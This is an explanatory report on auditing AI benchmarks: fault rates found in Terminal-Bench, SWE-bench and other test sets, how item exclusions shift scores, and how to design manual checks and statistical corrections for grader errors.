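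The team applied this to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which people and language models had reviewed extensively before release. It found defects in 28 tasks (31%), including some that earlier audits and users had reported, and published the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some tasks had more than one defect. In 57% of the 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, the tests for one task required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but the instructions did not mention this. In 43%, an outside dependency had changed, and in 29%, the environment or its resource limits were at fault.

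The agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list of repairs, which gives a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with the maintainers more than independent accuracy, because the agents had helped to compile the list.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, mostly upwards. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50%, because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. A few repairs made the tests stricter, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before.

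The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. For n agents whose ranks change by d₁, …, dₙ, it is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

With 19 agents, a rank correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved by one or two places, and the largest move was three. The ranking is stable enough to distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but not to decide between neighbours. Repairing questions can change rankings much more when many models score close to the maximum. In the GSM8K revision that Truong and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last place to second.

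### Engineers' reviews of two programming tests

OpenAI has audited two sets of programming tasks by having several engineers judge each task. For the older set, SWE-bench Verified, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024 so that OpenAI could select 500 sound ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every reported fault.

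They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covers a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other errors that the programmers had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had other faults.

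OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and attempted solutions for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. In one of two separate reviews that followed, agents based on Codex examined each flagged task several times, ran its tests and inspected the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all 731.

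In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task. They were trained on the benchmark's aims and the kinds of fault, and formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. They then assigned a label and a severity, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Their labels for the type of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The largest difference was in tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers saw as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

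OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best model passed 80.3% of the full set. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. Others may come from lucky guesses about hidden requirements or from solutions in the project history.

### What selection does to the rates

The audits report very different rates partly because they chose their items differently:

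| Test | Items | How the auditors chose items for review | Faulty | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | AI-assisted review of the set, then human review | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | Agents' review of every task, plus users' reports | 28 | 31% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | 16% |
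| MMLU (part) | 5,406 | 69 on which 12 models all rejected the key | 63 | 1.2% |

The 59.4% rate for SWE-bench Verified applies only to problems that o3 often failed. Faulty problems are common in this group because tests that reject correct solutions cause failures. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, which would be the overall rate only if the other 362 were all sound. If 5% of those were also faulty, the overall rate would be 20%. The gap is wider in the MMLU preprint, where 91% of the disputed keys were wrong but only 1.2% of all keys were shown to be wrong this way.

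*From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys of 612 medical questions from three groups, mixed together so that it could not tell which group a question came from. It did not see any model's answer, and had to choose its own before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined each of the 136 objections, and 125 stood.

| Group | Questions | Faulty | Rate |
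|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models wrong | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All 12 models right (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

An audit of the first group alone would have suggested that most of the test was faulty. Only 22 of the 125 keys were plainly wrong. Most of the others belonged to questions that were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer, so the fault rate depends as much on how a fault is defined as on which questions are audited. The zero in the last row is based on 60 questions, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The audit may also have missed faults in that row, because if all 12 models have learned the same mistake as the key, the auditing model may have learned it too.

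Auditors who look only at failures mainly find correct answers that were marked wrong. They tend to miss lenient tests, because those produce passes. Even a task that models solve reliably can be faulty. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The 445 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the filter did not flag received neither of the two closer reviews, so the number of faults among them is unknown.

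A random sample avoids this bias if reviewers check every item in it. Buchanan and colleagues ran their agents on 34 random tasks from a draft of another collection, Harbor-Index, and the Harbor-Index developers reviewed all 34 by hand. The developers confirmed defects in 12 of the 14 tasks that the agents had flagged. They also found defects that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader whose verdict varied from run to run and a question with two plausible answers. Random selection doesn't help if the reviewers overlook most of the errors, as the FrontierMath subsample shows.

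Corrections can also be unfair to some models when researchers check only a selection of answers. For *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, the researchers read every answer marked wrong for a few models and one human player, and found correct alternatives that the key lacked. They realized that this favored the models whose answers they had read. Reading all 18,866 different answers marked wrong was impractical, so they checked every one that occurred at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored everyone. A correct answer that only one model gives can still count as wrong.

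### Models that help to correct their own tests

Most of these audits used language models to find faults in tests that grade language models. One objection is that this will bias the tests towards the models' own answers. If the models share a misconception, they will all reject the same correct answer in the key, and their long justifications may persuade a reviewer who has little time.

The usual reply is that people make the decisions, and from the records they do seem to exercise judgment. The Terminal-Bench maintainers left 15 of the 35 flagged tasks out of the final repairs. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their opinions before seeing the filter's analysis and found more faults than the agents. *From Small to Large* is weaker in this respect, because a model made the first judgment on every answer key.

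Human reviewers can only judge the items they are given. If those items are chosen because models failed them, corrections will mostly raise scores, even if every correction is right. This affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models. Removing the 125 faulty medical questions raised all 12 models' scores by two to three points and changed their order only by separating two that had been tied. The risk to rankings is greater when the failures come from one developer's models, as they did with o3 for SWE-bench Verified. A problem whose fault made other companies' models fail, but not o3, would not have been among the 138 reviewed. Whether faulty items are then removed, repaired or kept can add to that developer's advantage.

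OpenAI has a direct interest in these audits because it publishes its own models' scores on the tests it examines. It also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI attributed many failures to the test at a time when progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But OpenAI had to retract its own recommendation after the SWE-Bench Pro audit, and it described examples of faulty tests in enough detail for others to check. An outside team could test the 30% estimate by reviewing a random sample of all 731 tasks, including those that every leading model passes.

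## When may a question be excluded, and what does that do to the score?

After an audit finds a faulty question, the tester must decide whether to count it. Testers also leave out sound questions, for instance because their computers cannot run them or because every model now solves them. Any exclusion changes the mix of questions, so the same model can get a different score.

Suppose a test has 100 items, 80 easy and 20 hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Its score is 72 + 6 = 78%. Now ten of the hard items time out and the tester drops them. The model still gets 72 easy items right and, on average, 3 of the ten remaining hard ones, so its score rises to 75 out of 90, or 83.3%. Counting the ten timeouts as wrong gives 75%, which is too low. To recover the 78%, the tester has to run the ten items again.

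In general, let S be the score on all n items, and let a be the share of the d dropped items that the model would have got right. Dropping them changes the score by

d(S − a) / (n − d).

In the example, the score rises by 10 × (0.78 − 0.30) / 90, or 5.3 points. The score stays the same only if the model's accuracy on the dropped items equals its accuracy on the whole test. Separate scores for easy and hard items show the cause, because they stay at 90% and 30% while the total rises.

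The same check applies to larger exclusions. When OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the original benchmark, GPT-4o's score doubled to 33.2%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The total score does not show whether the selection removed impossible tasks or only hard ones. But the tasks are labeled by difficulty, and if GPT-4o's success rate rose within each level, an easier mix of levels cannot fully explain the increase.

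### Five reasons and two tests

An exclusion is easiest to defend if the tester set the rule before seeing the results and applied it to every model. The common reasons for excluding a question differ in how well they meet these two conditions.

| Reason | Can the tester fix the rule first? | Does it treat models alike? |
|---|---|---|
| The item is faulty | Partly; testers can define a fault in advance, but often find it through the results | Yes, if the search for faults does not depend on one model's failures |
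| The infrastructure cannot run it | Yes, by running the reference solution first | Yes, if all models have the same list |
| The grader cannot handle it | Yes, from the question and the reference answer | Yes |
| Every model solves it | Only for models released later | Mostly, but a weaker model escapes any failures on it |
| One model refused it | No, unless a pilot run with other models sets the list | No, it favours the model that refused |

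### Rules that testers choose after seeing the results

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reviewed how researchers treated extreme reaction times in about 30 articles. Some dropped responses faster than a fixed cut-off of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and others dropped the fastest 2.5%. Each cut-off is defensible, so researchers who decide late which data to leave out can try several and report the most convenient one without intending to deceive.

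To show that the freedoms psychologists commonly allow themselves can produce false results, researchers had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles group was 1.4 years younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's age, and the researchers got this result by using several of those freedoms.

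Simmons and colleagues also simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect. A test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of them. Being free to drop one of three experimental conditions raised the rate to 12.6%. When they were also free to choose between outcome measures, collect more data and control for gender, the rate reached 60.7%.

The simulations did not cover dropping single observations, which is closer to excluding benchmark items, so the same mechanism applies here but these percentages don't. A tester who decides separately whether to drop timeouts, refusals and tasks with unstable tests has eight possible scores to choose from. If eight comparisons of two equally good models were independent, at least one would show a significant difference at the 5% level 34% of the time. The eight sets share most of their items, so the true rate is lower, but still above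 5%.

Simmons and colleagues let researchers exclude observations but require them to also report the results with those observations included. This rule suits benchmarks because testers often learn that a task is broken only when strong models fail it.

Checking only the items a model fails can distort comparisons between models and overstate how common faulty items are. Suppose models A and B both get 78 of 100 items right, but 12 items have such poor tests that passing them is a matter of luck. Each model passes six of the 12, and B passes three of the six that A fails. A's developer reads A's failures and removes the six faulty items among them from both models' scores. A now has 78 out of 94 (83.0%) and B has 75 out of 94 (79.8%). If the developer had found and removed all 12, both would have 72 out of 88 (81.8%).

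Every removed item was faulty and the developer removed it for both models, yet model A gained a lead of 3.2 points. To treat models equally, developers therefore need to search for faulty items among the failures of all the models or, better, among their passes as well.

### The tasks that OpenAI could not run

OpenAI (2025) tested its models o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 23 did not run on its internal infrastructure. It used the same 477 tasks for every run, so none of its models gained an advantage from being given different tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the 477 tasks, or 52.1% if the 23 excluded tasks count as failures.

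OpenAI reports 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for o3, again without the 23 tasks. The same calculation puts GPT-5 between 71.5% and 76.1% on all 500 tasks, and o3 between 65.9% and 70.5%. These ranges don't overlap, so including the excluded tasks could not reverse their order. But a model that scored 74% on all 500 tasks could be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it.

Other testers left out different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set of 484 tasks, which omits 16 that do not run reliably on Epoch AI's machines. Some of the 16 have tests that need network access, which Epoch AI blocks to stop agents from looking up solutions, so even a sound task can be impossible to run.

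Excluding the 16 tasks barely changes GPT-5 Mini's score. On the public leaderboard's results, it would score 59.8% on all 500 tasks and 59.9% on the remaining 484, because it solved about ten of the 16, much the same rate as on the rest. At worst, the exclusions would raise a model's score by 3.2 points, from 96.8% to 100%, if it solved all 484 remaining tasks and none of the 16. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect, since models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in an earlier series of runs.

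Excluding even a few questions can change a ranking when the leading scores are close. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. The first and third are four tasks apart out of 500, so leaving out 16 or 23 tasks could change their order. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

A tester can decide which tasks to exclude for technical reasons before testing any model, by running each task's reference solution several times and leaving out the tasks on which it fails. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, offers subsets of version 3.0 for testers who lack graphics processors or cannot run tasks that need several containers (isolated software environments). A score on such a subset should be reported with the subset's name. Excluded tasks should be restored once the technical problem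 is fixed. Anthropic ran 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the other 11 and used all 500 for later models.

### A separate list for each model, or one for all

Suppose the model in the worked example, whose true score is 78%, has a competitor that gets 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right, or 80% overall. If ten hard items time out for the first model only, and the tester drops them from that model's score only, the first model appears to lead by 83.3% to 80%. If the tester drops the same ten items for both models, the competitor has 76 right answers out of 90 and leads by 84.4% to 83.3%. This restores the correct order, although both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.1.

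The set of items common to all models is therefore the better basis for a ranking, but it becomes impractical when many models each lose different items. If 20 models independently lose a random 5% of the items, only 36% of the items have a result from all 20. Each new model would also change the scores of the models already ranked. An exclusion list based on properties of the items, such as a need for network access, avoids both problems.

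Scoring all models on the same tasks does not make it fair to remove a task because one model refused it. Suppose two models each solve half of 66 tasks, and one model refuses two further tasks that the other solves. On all 68 tasks, the model that refused is 2.9 percentage points behind. Removing the two tasks for both models makes their scores equal. Removing them is reasonable if the score is meant to measure skill at the work, since a refusal does not show inability. But a buyer who needs the work done would want to know about the 2.9-point gap.

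Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals. Artificial Analysis instead keeps a question in its index if every available provider of a proprietary model blocks it. This may lower the model's score, though the firm considers the effect immaterial. If the tester keeps such questions and reports refusals separately, readers can work out the score with or without them.

Artificial Analysis also keeps questions with images that some models cannot view. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam (a difficult test covering many disciplines), has 272 questions with images. Models without image input get only the text of these questions, but the firm still grades them on all 1,000. A model that failed every image question could score at most 72.8%. That score would fairly describe how much of the test the model can do, but it would be a poor measure of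 the model's knowledge. A second score on the 728 text questions would measure knowledge better.

### Tasks that every model solves

Terminal-Bench 4.0 also dropped two tasks as saturated. A task is saturated if every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it in five out of five attempts. Artificial Analysis uses a similar rule for CritPt v2, a set of 70 science problems. Its index counts only 40 of them, because seven leading models had already solved the other 30 in all five attempts at launch.

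Two models that solve 56 and 49 problems on a 70-problem test score 80% and 70%. If both solved all 30 of the easier problems, excluding those leaves them with 26 and 19 of the 40 harder ones, or 65% and 47.5%. The gap grows from 10 points to 17.5, but it is still seven problems. Chance variation, measured in points, grows by the same factor, so the wider gap is no stronger evidence that one model is better.

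Saving computing time is a good reason to remove such easy problems, but if a small model would fail some of them, those failures are no longer counted. Nobody would notice if a new model had become worse at them, either. Artificial Analysis avoids this by running all 70 problems and also publishing a score for the full set.

### Removal, repair or a warning

A question that one grader cannot handle may suit another. Ballon and colleagues' revision of the olympiad set Omni-MATH therefore keeps its 247 unsuitable problems and labels them so that testers can filter them out. The revision labels 115 as asking for a proof, 61 as depending on an image, 54 as asking for an estimate and 25 as fit for deletion, with some problems in more than one group. The reference answer to a proof problem may be only "Yes, proven", which gives a judge nothing to compare a response with. A tester whose grader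 can check proofs could restore the 115 proof problems.

This exclusion meets both conditions because the labels are based on a mathematician's reading of the problems, not on the models' scores, and apply to every model. However, the score now covers only olympiad problems with a short final answer, not the writing of proofs.

Some questions should be excluded even though models answer them correctly. One of the 25 questions asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular competition in 2023. Nobody could work this out without the question papers. GPT-5 still gave the right answer and the judge accepted it, so removing the question lowers the model's score.

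Repairing faulty questions preserves more of the test than removing them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed about 650 questions from Humanity's Last Exam unchanged and revised about 1,150 others. Without the revised questions, the standard error of a score near 50% would be about 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.2, and subjects in which errors are common would have lost most of their questions. But a revised question is partly new and needs a fresh check, because the reviser can introduce an error or make the question easier.

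The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the original exam, also made HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis, they cleaned and refined questions with help from research communities and divided the final 1,000 equally between reasoning and knowledge. That description does not include the rule for choosing which questions to keep, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the selection made the new set easier or harder. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing HLE-Diamond scores with those from its earlier test, which used 2,158 text-only questions from the full exam.

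Terminal-Bench 4.0 is hard to compare with the previous version because several things changed at once. It has 66 tasks, down from 74. Besides the tasks already mentioned, the maintainers removed two with public solutions and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They also gave agents eight hours for every task and adjusted memory and processing power. They revised 19 tasks according to their announcement, or 20 according to the Terminal-Bench page at Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project. That page gives scores for both versions. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored if it had failed all eight removed tasks and nothing else had changed.

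| Model | Version 3.0 (%) | Version 4.0 (%) | Highest score that removal alone could produce (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7 | 53.9 | 47.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1 | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6 | 37.3 | 38.8 |

Removing questions cannot explain the whole rise in either Claude model's score. At least six points must come from the repairs, the more generous limits, different agent settings or chance. Removal alone could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's rise. Sol was half a point ahead of Fable 5 on the old version and is 7.2 points behind on the new one, but the published totals are not detailed enough to tell which change caused the reversal.

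To make such breaks visible, Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by what testers must do. A change in the first number means they have to run the agents again, because the tasks or the environment changed. A change in the second means they only have to regrade stored work, and a change in the third means old results remain valid. Terminal-Bench also requires a new run when tasks are removed. If nothing else has changed, this is stricter than necessary, since anyone with the old result for each task can recalculate the average over the remaining tasks.

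Keeping a faulty item with a warning preserves comparison with old scores, which matters most when the old models are no longer available. The warning has to make clear whether the fault makes scores too low or too high. Most of the 82 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI found faulty reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low. But a model that solves 97% of the 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82. Faulty tasks can hide little of that model's ability, but some of its passes may come from memory of the original solutions, so a warning about unfair failures would mislead readers.

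The best choice is to repair a faulty question if the fault is clear and someone can check the correction, and otherwise to remove it for every model. If a question is sound but the current grader or infrastructure cannot handle it, it should stay in the dataset with a label. Whenever the dataset changes, running a few models on both versions lets readers relate new scores to old ones.

### A minimal exclusion table

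A report can document its exclusions in a short table, like the one below for the 100-item example, in a run with 75 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 10 timeouts. Timeouts count as wrong in the score with the items included. Each row except the last shows the effect of one exclusion alone.

| Item | Reason | Time of decision | Score with | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Its test needs network access | Before the run | 75.0% | 75.8% |
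| 31 | The answer key is wrong and accepted a wrong answer | After the run, in a review of all items | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| 81–90 | Timeouts on hard items | After the run | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| All 12 | – | – | 75.0% | 84.1% |

Almost all of the rise in the score comes from excluding the ten items that timed out. That exclusion is also the hardest to justify, so the tester should rerun those items before publishing a score. A table comparing models should show both scores for every model, because excluding the same items can raise one model's score and lower another's.

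## How should manual checks be designed?

A person can read stored replies to find out how often the harness scores them wrongly and why. These two aims need different samples. Only a random sample gives an error rate that applies to the whole run. Reading the replies most likely to be scored wrongly, such as those that no extraction pattern matched or those on which two graders disagree, is a quicker way to find causes.

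### Random samples, strata and flagged cases

Suppose a harness passes 6,000 of a model's 10,000 replies and fails the other 4,000. A tester reads 100 random passes and finds two wrong verdicts, then reads 100 random failures and finds 12. The plain average is 7%, but passes are more common than failures, so the estimated error rate for the whole run is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%.

Testers can use the same readings to correct the score. If the reported score is 60%, and 98% of the passes and 12% of the failures are right answers, the corrected score is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 12% = 63.6%. A tester who read only the failures would get 64.8%, because they would miss the 2% of passes that are wrong.

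Dividing the replies into groups, called strata, before sampling ensures that checkers read enough replies from each group. The strata should separate the models as well as the outcomes, because a pattern that fits one model's phrasing can miss another's. Refusals and cut-off replies need their own strata if they are common enough to affect the score.

Flagged or disputed cases alone cannot give an error rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how much the selection matters. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. The scorer's results differed from the reference labels for 20% of replies in a sample of 550 that deliberately included many difficult ones, but for only 7.6% in a balanced sample of 288. For one prompt, the scorer's precision (the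 share of the claims it marked as unsupported that really were) was 66.7% in the first sample and 95.8% in the second. The reference labels came from another language model, so these figures measure disagreement between two programs, but human labels would not have removed the effect of the selection.

A tester can estimate the overall error rate by checking the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a screening program flags 100 of 2,000 replies, and a person reads all 100 and finds that the harness scored 40 wrongly. The error rate is then at least 2%. If the person also reads 300 random replies from the other 1,900 and finds no errors, it is unlikely that more than about 1% of the 1,900, or 19 replies, were scored wrongly, which puts the total error rate between 2% and 3%. Reading a simple random sample of 400 replies would take the same work, but if it contained eight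 errors, as expected at a rate of 2%, the range would be wider, from 1.0% to 3.9%.

### Blinding and independent readers

A reader who knows the harness's verdict may accept it too easily. FrontierMath's early reviewers probably did this with the authors' solutions, while OpenAI's engineers avoided it in the SWE-Bench Pro audit. A reader who knows which model wrote a reply may also judge a well-regarded model too leniently. To prevent both problems, a short program can shuffle the replies of all the models, remove the model names and hide the verdicts. This never hides the models' identities completely, because some have a recognizable style or name themselves. Crayton also recommends not telling readers the study's hypothesis or the expected direction of the result.

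In multiple-choice tests, the tester can hide the reference answer from the reader too. The reader records which option the reply gives, if any, and a program then compares this with the reference. For free-form answers, the reader normally needs to see the reference to judge whether, for example, "5 dollars" matches "$5".

A second person should read at least part of the sample without seeing the first reader's labels. The usual measure of how well they agree is Cohen's kappa,

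κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of replies on which the readers agree. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two readers each mark 90 of 100 replies as correct and agree on 86. Their chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22. The 86% sounds good, but of the 17 replies that at least one reader marked as wrong, they agreed on only three. If each reader had marked half the replies as correct, the same 86% would have given a kappa of 0.72.

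*Judging the Judges* (2024) compares nine judge models with human readers on answers to TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but its kappa was only 0.62. Even judges with a kappa above 0.80 gave some models scores up to 5 points away from the human scores. Simply checking whether the reply contained the reference answer had a lower kappa than GPT-4 Turbo, but it ranked the nine tested models more like people did. Its errors were more systematic, so they distorted the comparison less. A report should therefore give the numbers of false passes and false failures as well as the kappa.

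Three people read 600 of these answers and agreed so closely that the study used one reader per answer from then on. This saved work, but the evidence that one reader is enough is weaker than it looks. The study compared each reader with the majority vote of all three, which includes that reader's own vote and so raises the agreement. If each reader independently errs on 5% of answers, each agrees with the majority about 95% of the time but with another reader only 90.5% of the time. All 600 answers also came from one model, Llama-2 7B, and another model's answers may be harder to judge.

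When two readers disagree, a third person can decide, or the two can discuss the case. Kappa should come from the labels they gave before any discussion, since it is meant to show how reliable a single reading is.

### How many replies to read

A harness may make errors even if a manual check finds none. If the true error rate is e, the probability of finding no errors in n random readings is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 300 readings and an error rate of 1%, this probability is about 5%, so a clean sample of 300 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. For a clean sample of n readings, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

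If the readers do find errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. For a share e of errors in n readings, its limits are

(e + z²/2n ± z√(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Five errors in 100 readings give an interval of about 2% to 11%. Twenty errors in 400 give 3.3% to 7.6%, so four times the work makes the interval roughly half as wide.

These sample sizes apply to each rate the tester wants to report. If 300 readings cover ten models equally, each model has 30, and a model with no errors in 30 readings could still have an error rate of almost 10%. Comparing error rates takes more readings. Crayton estimates that detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 replies without an unsupported claim under each prompt. The formulas also assume independent readings, so 300 replies to 30 questions provide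 less information than 300 replies to different questions.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

A grader's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a manual check has estimated both, the tester can correct the reported score s with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

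corrected score = (s + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for scores from judge models. The table applies it to two invented models, first with each model's own sensitivity and then with their average sensitivity, 0.94.

| | Observed score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected separately | Corrected with the average |
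|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| Model B | 62% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 62.5% | 65.2% |

The grader marks 10% of A's correct answers as wrong but only 2% of B's, perhaps because A words its answers unusually. When each model's score is corrected with its own error rate, A leads by 3.4 points. When both are corrected with one pooled error rate, B appears to lead by 2.2 points, slightly more than before the correction.

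A scorer's error rates can also differ between prompts given to the same models. In Crayton's balanced sample, the scorer's overall F1 (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. With 48 replies per prompt, chance could explain much of that range (p = 0.11). A larger comparison on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence of a difference. One prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

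The correction adds uncertainty of its own. If p is the corrected score, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, n the number of questions, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of right and wrong answers in the manual check, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

With 1,000 questions, and 100 right and 100 wrong answers checked for each model, A's lead of 3.4 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the check would have revealed a possible reversal without establishing it. A tester who cares only about these 1,000 questions can leave out the first term, but would still have to check about 215 right and 215 wrong answers per model for the lead to be significant at the 5% level.

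The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and a small value magnifies every error in the estimates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge model Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gave a difference near zero, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

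Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not need the sensitivity or specificity. A person marks a random sample of the model's replies. The tester subtracts the automatic score on that sample from the human score, then adds the difference to the automatic score for the whole test. If the harness gives model A 60% overall, and passes 118 of 200 sampled replies where the person passes 130, the corrected score is 60% + 6% = 66%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen one in large samples. A tuned version, which gives less weight to a poor judge's verdicts, was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests. On the biology questions it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead, at about 14 points.

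Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it still works if the manual check covered an easier or harder set of questions than the test, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Their argument assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, but Fiedler's results show that they can differ when the sets come from different models. It is usually better to read a random sample of each model's replies from the test itself. This avoids the mismatch in difficulty, so the tester can use prediction-powered inference, which is more precise.

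If people have to read replies anyway, the tester could ignore the judge and report the share of right answers in the human sample. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than this count. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to be more precise, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. None of the seven judge models they tested reached the required quality on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

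### Three published checks

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on simple tasks such as adding or sorting numbers. To validate their answer extraction, they checked a stratified random sample of 500 replies by hand and reported a success rate of 98.7%. They then left unreadable replies out of the accuracy figures.

The sample is large and well chosen, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The extraction program tries four methods in turn, with reported success rates between 72.1% and 94.2%. Weighted by the share of replies each method handled, these average 91.6%, so it is unclear how the whole program reached 98.7%. The paper also divides the failures into groups of 47%, 31% and 22%, which is impossible if only six or seven of the 500 replies (1.3%) failed. It defines success as a match between the extracted answer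 and the correct one, which confuses the program's accuracy with the model's.

The exclusion rule is a more serious problem. As the paper describes it, the program accepts an answer to a sorting task only if it contains the right numbers in the right order. A wrongly sorted list would then count as unreadable and be excluded from the denominator, so every model with at least one accepted answer would score 100% on sorting. Srivastava and colleagues exclude these answers on the grounds that the failures are genuine faults of the models, such as endless repetition or contradictory answers, but that is a reason to count them as wrong. The manual check supports the claim that extraction usually works, but it does not validate the accuracy of any single model.

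*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a language model for European languages, describes a more informative check. The team drew 100 random questions from each of four tests, and a person judged three models' answers to all of them, which makes 1,200 judgments. Two of the tests show the main result, in per cent:

| Model | MMLU, patterns | MMLU, reader | GSM8K, patterns | GSM8K, reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
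| Llama-3.3-70B | 84 | 89 | 57 | 92 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 79 | 85 | 59 | 90 |
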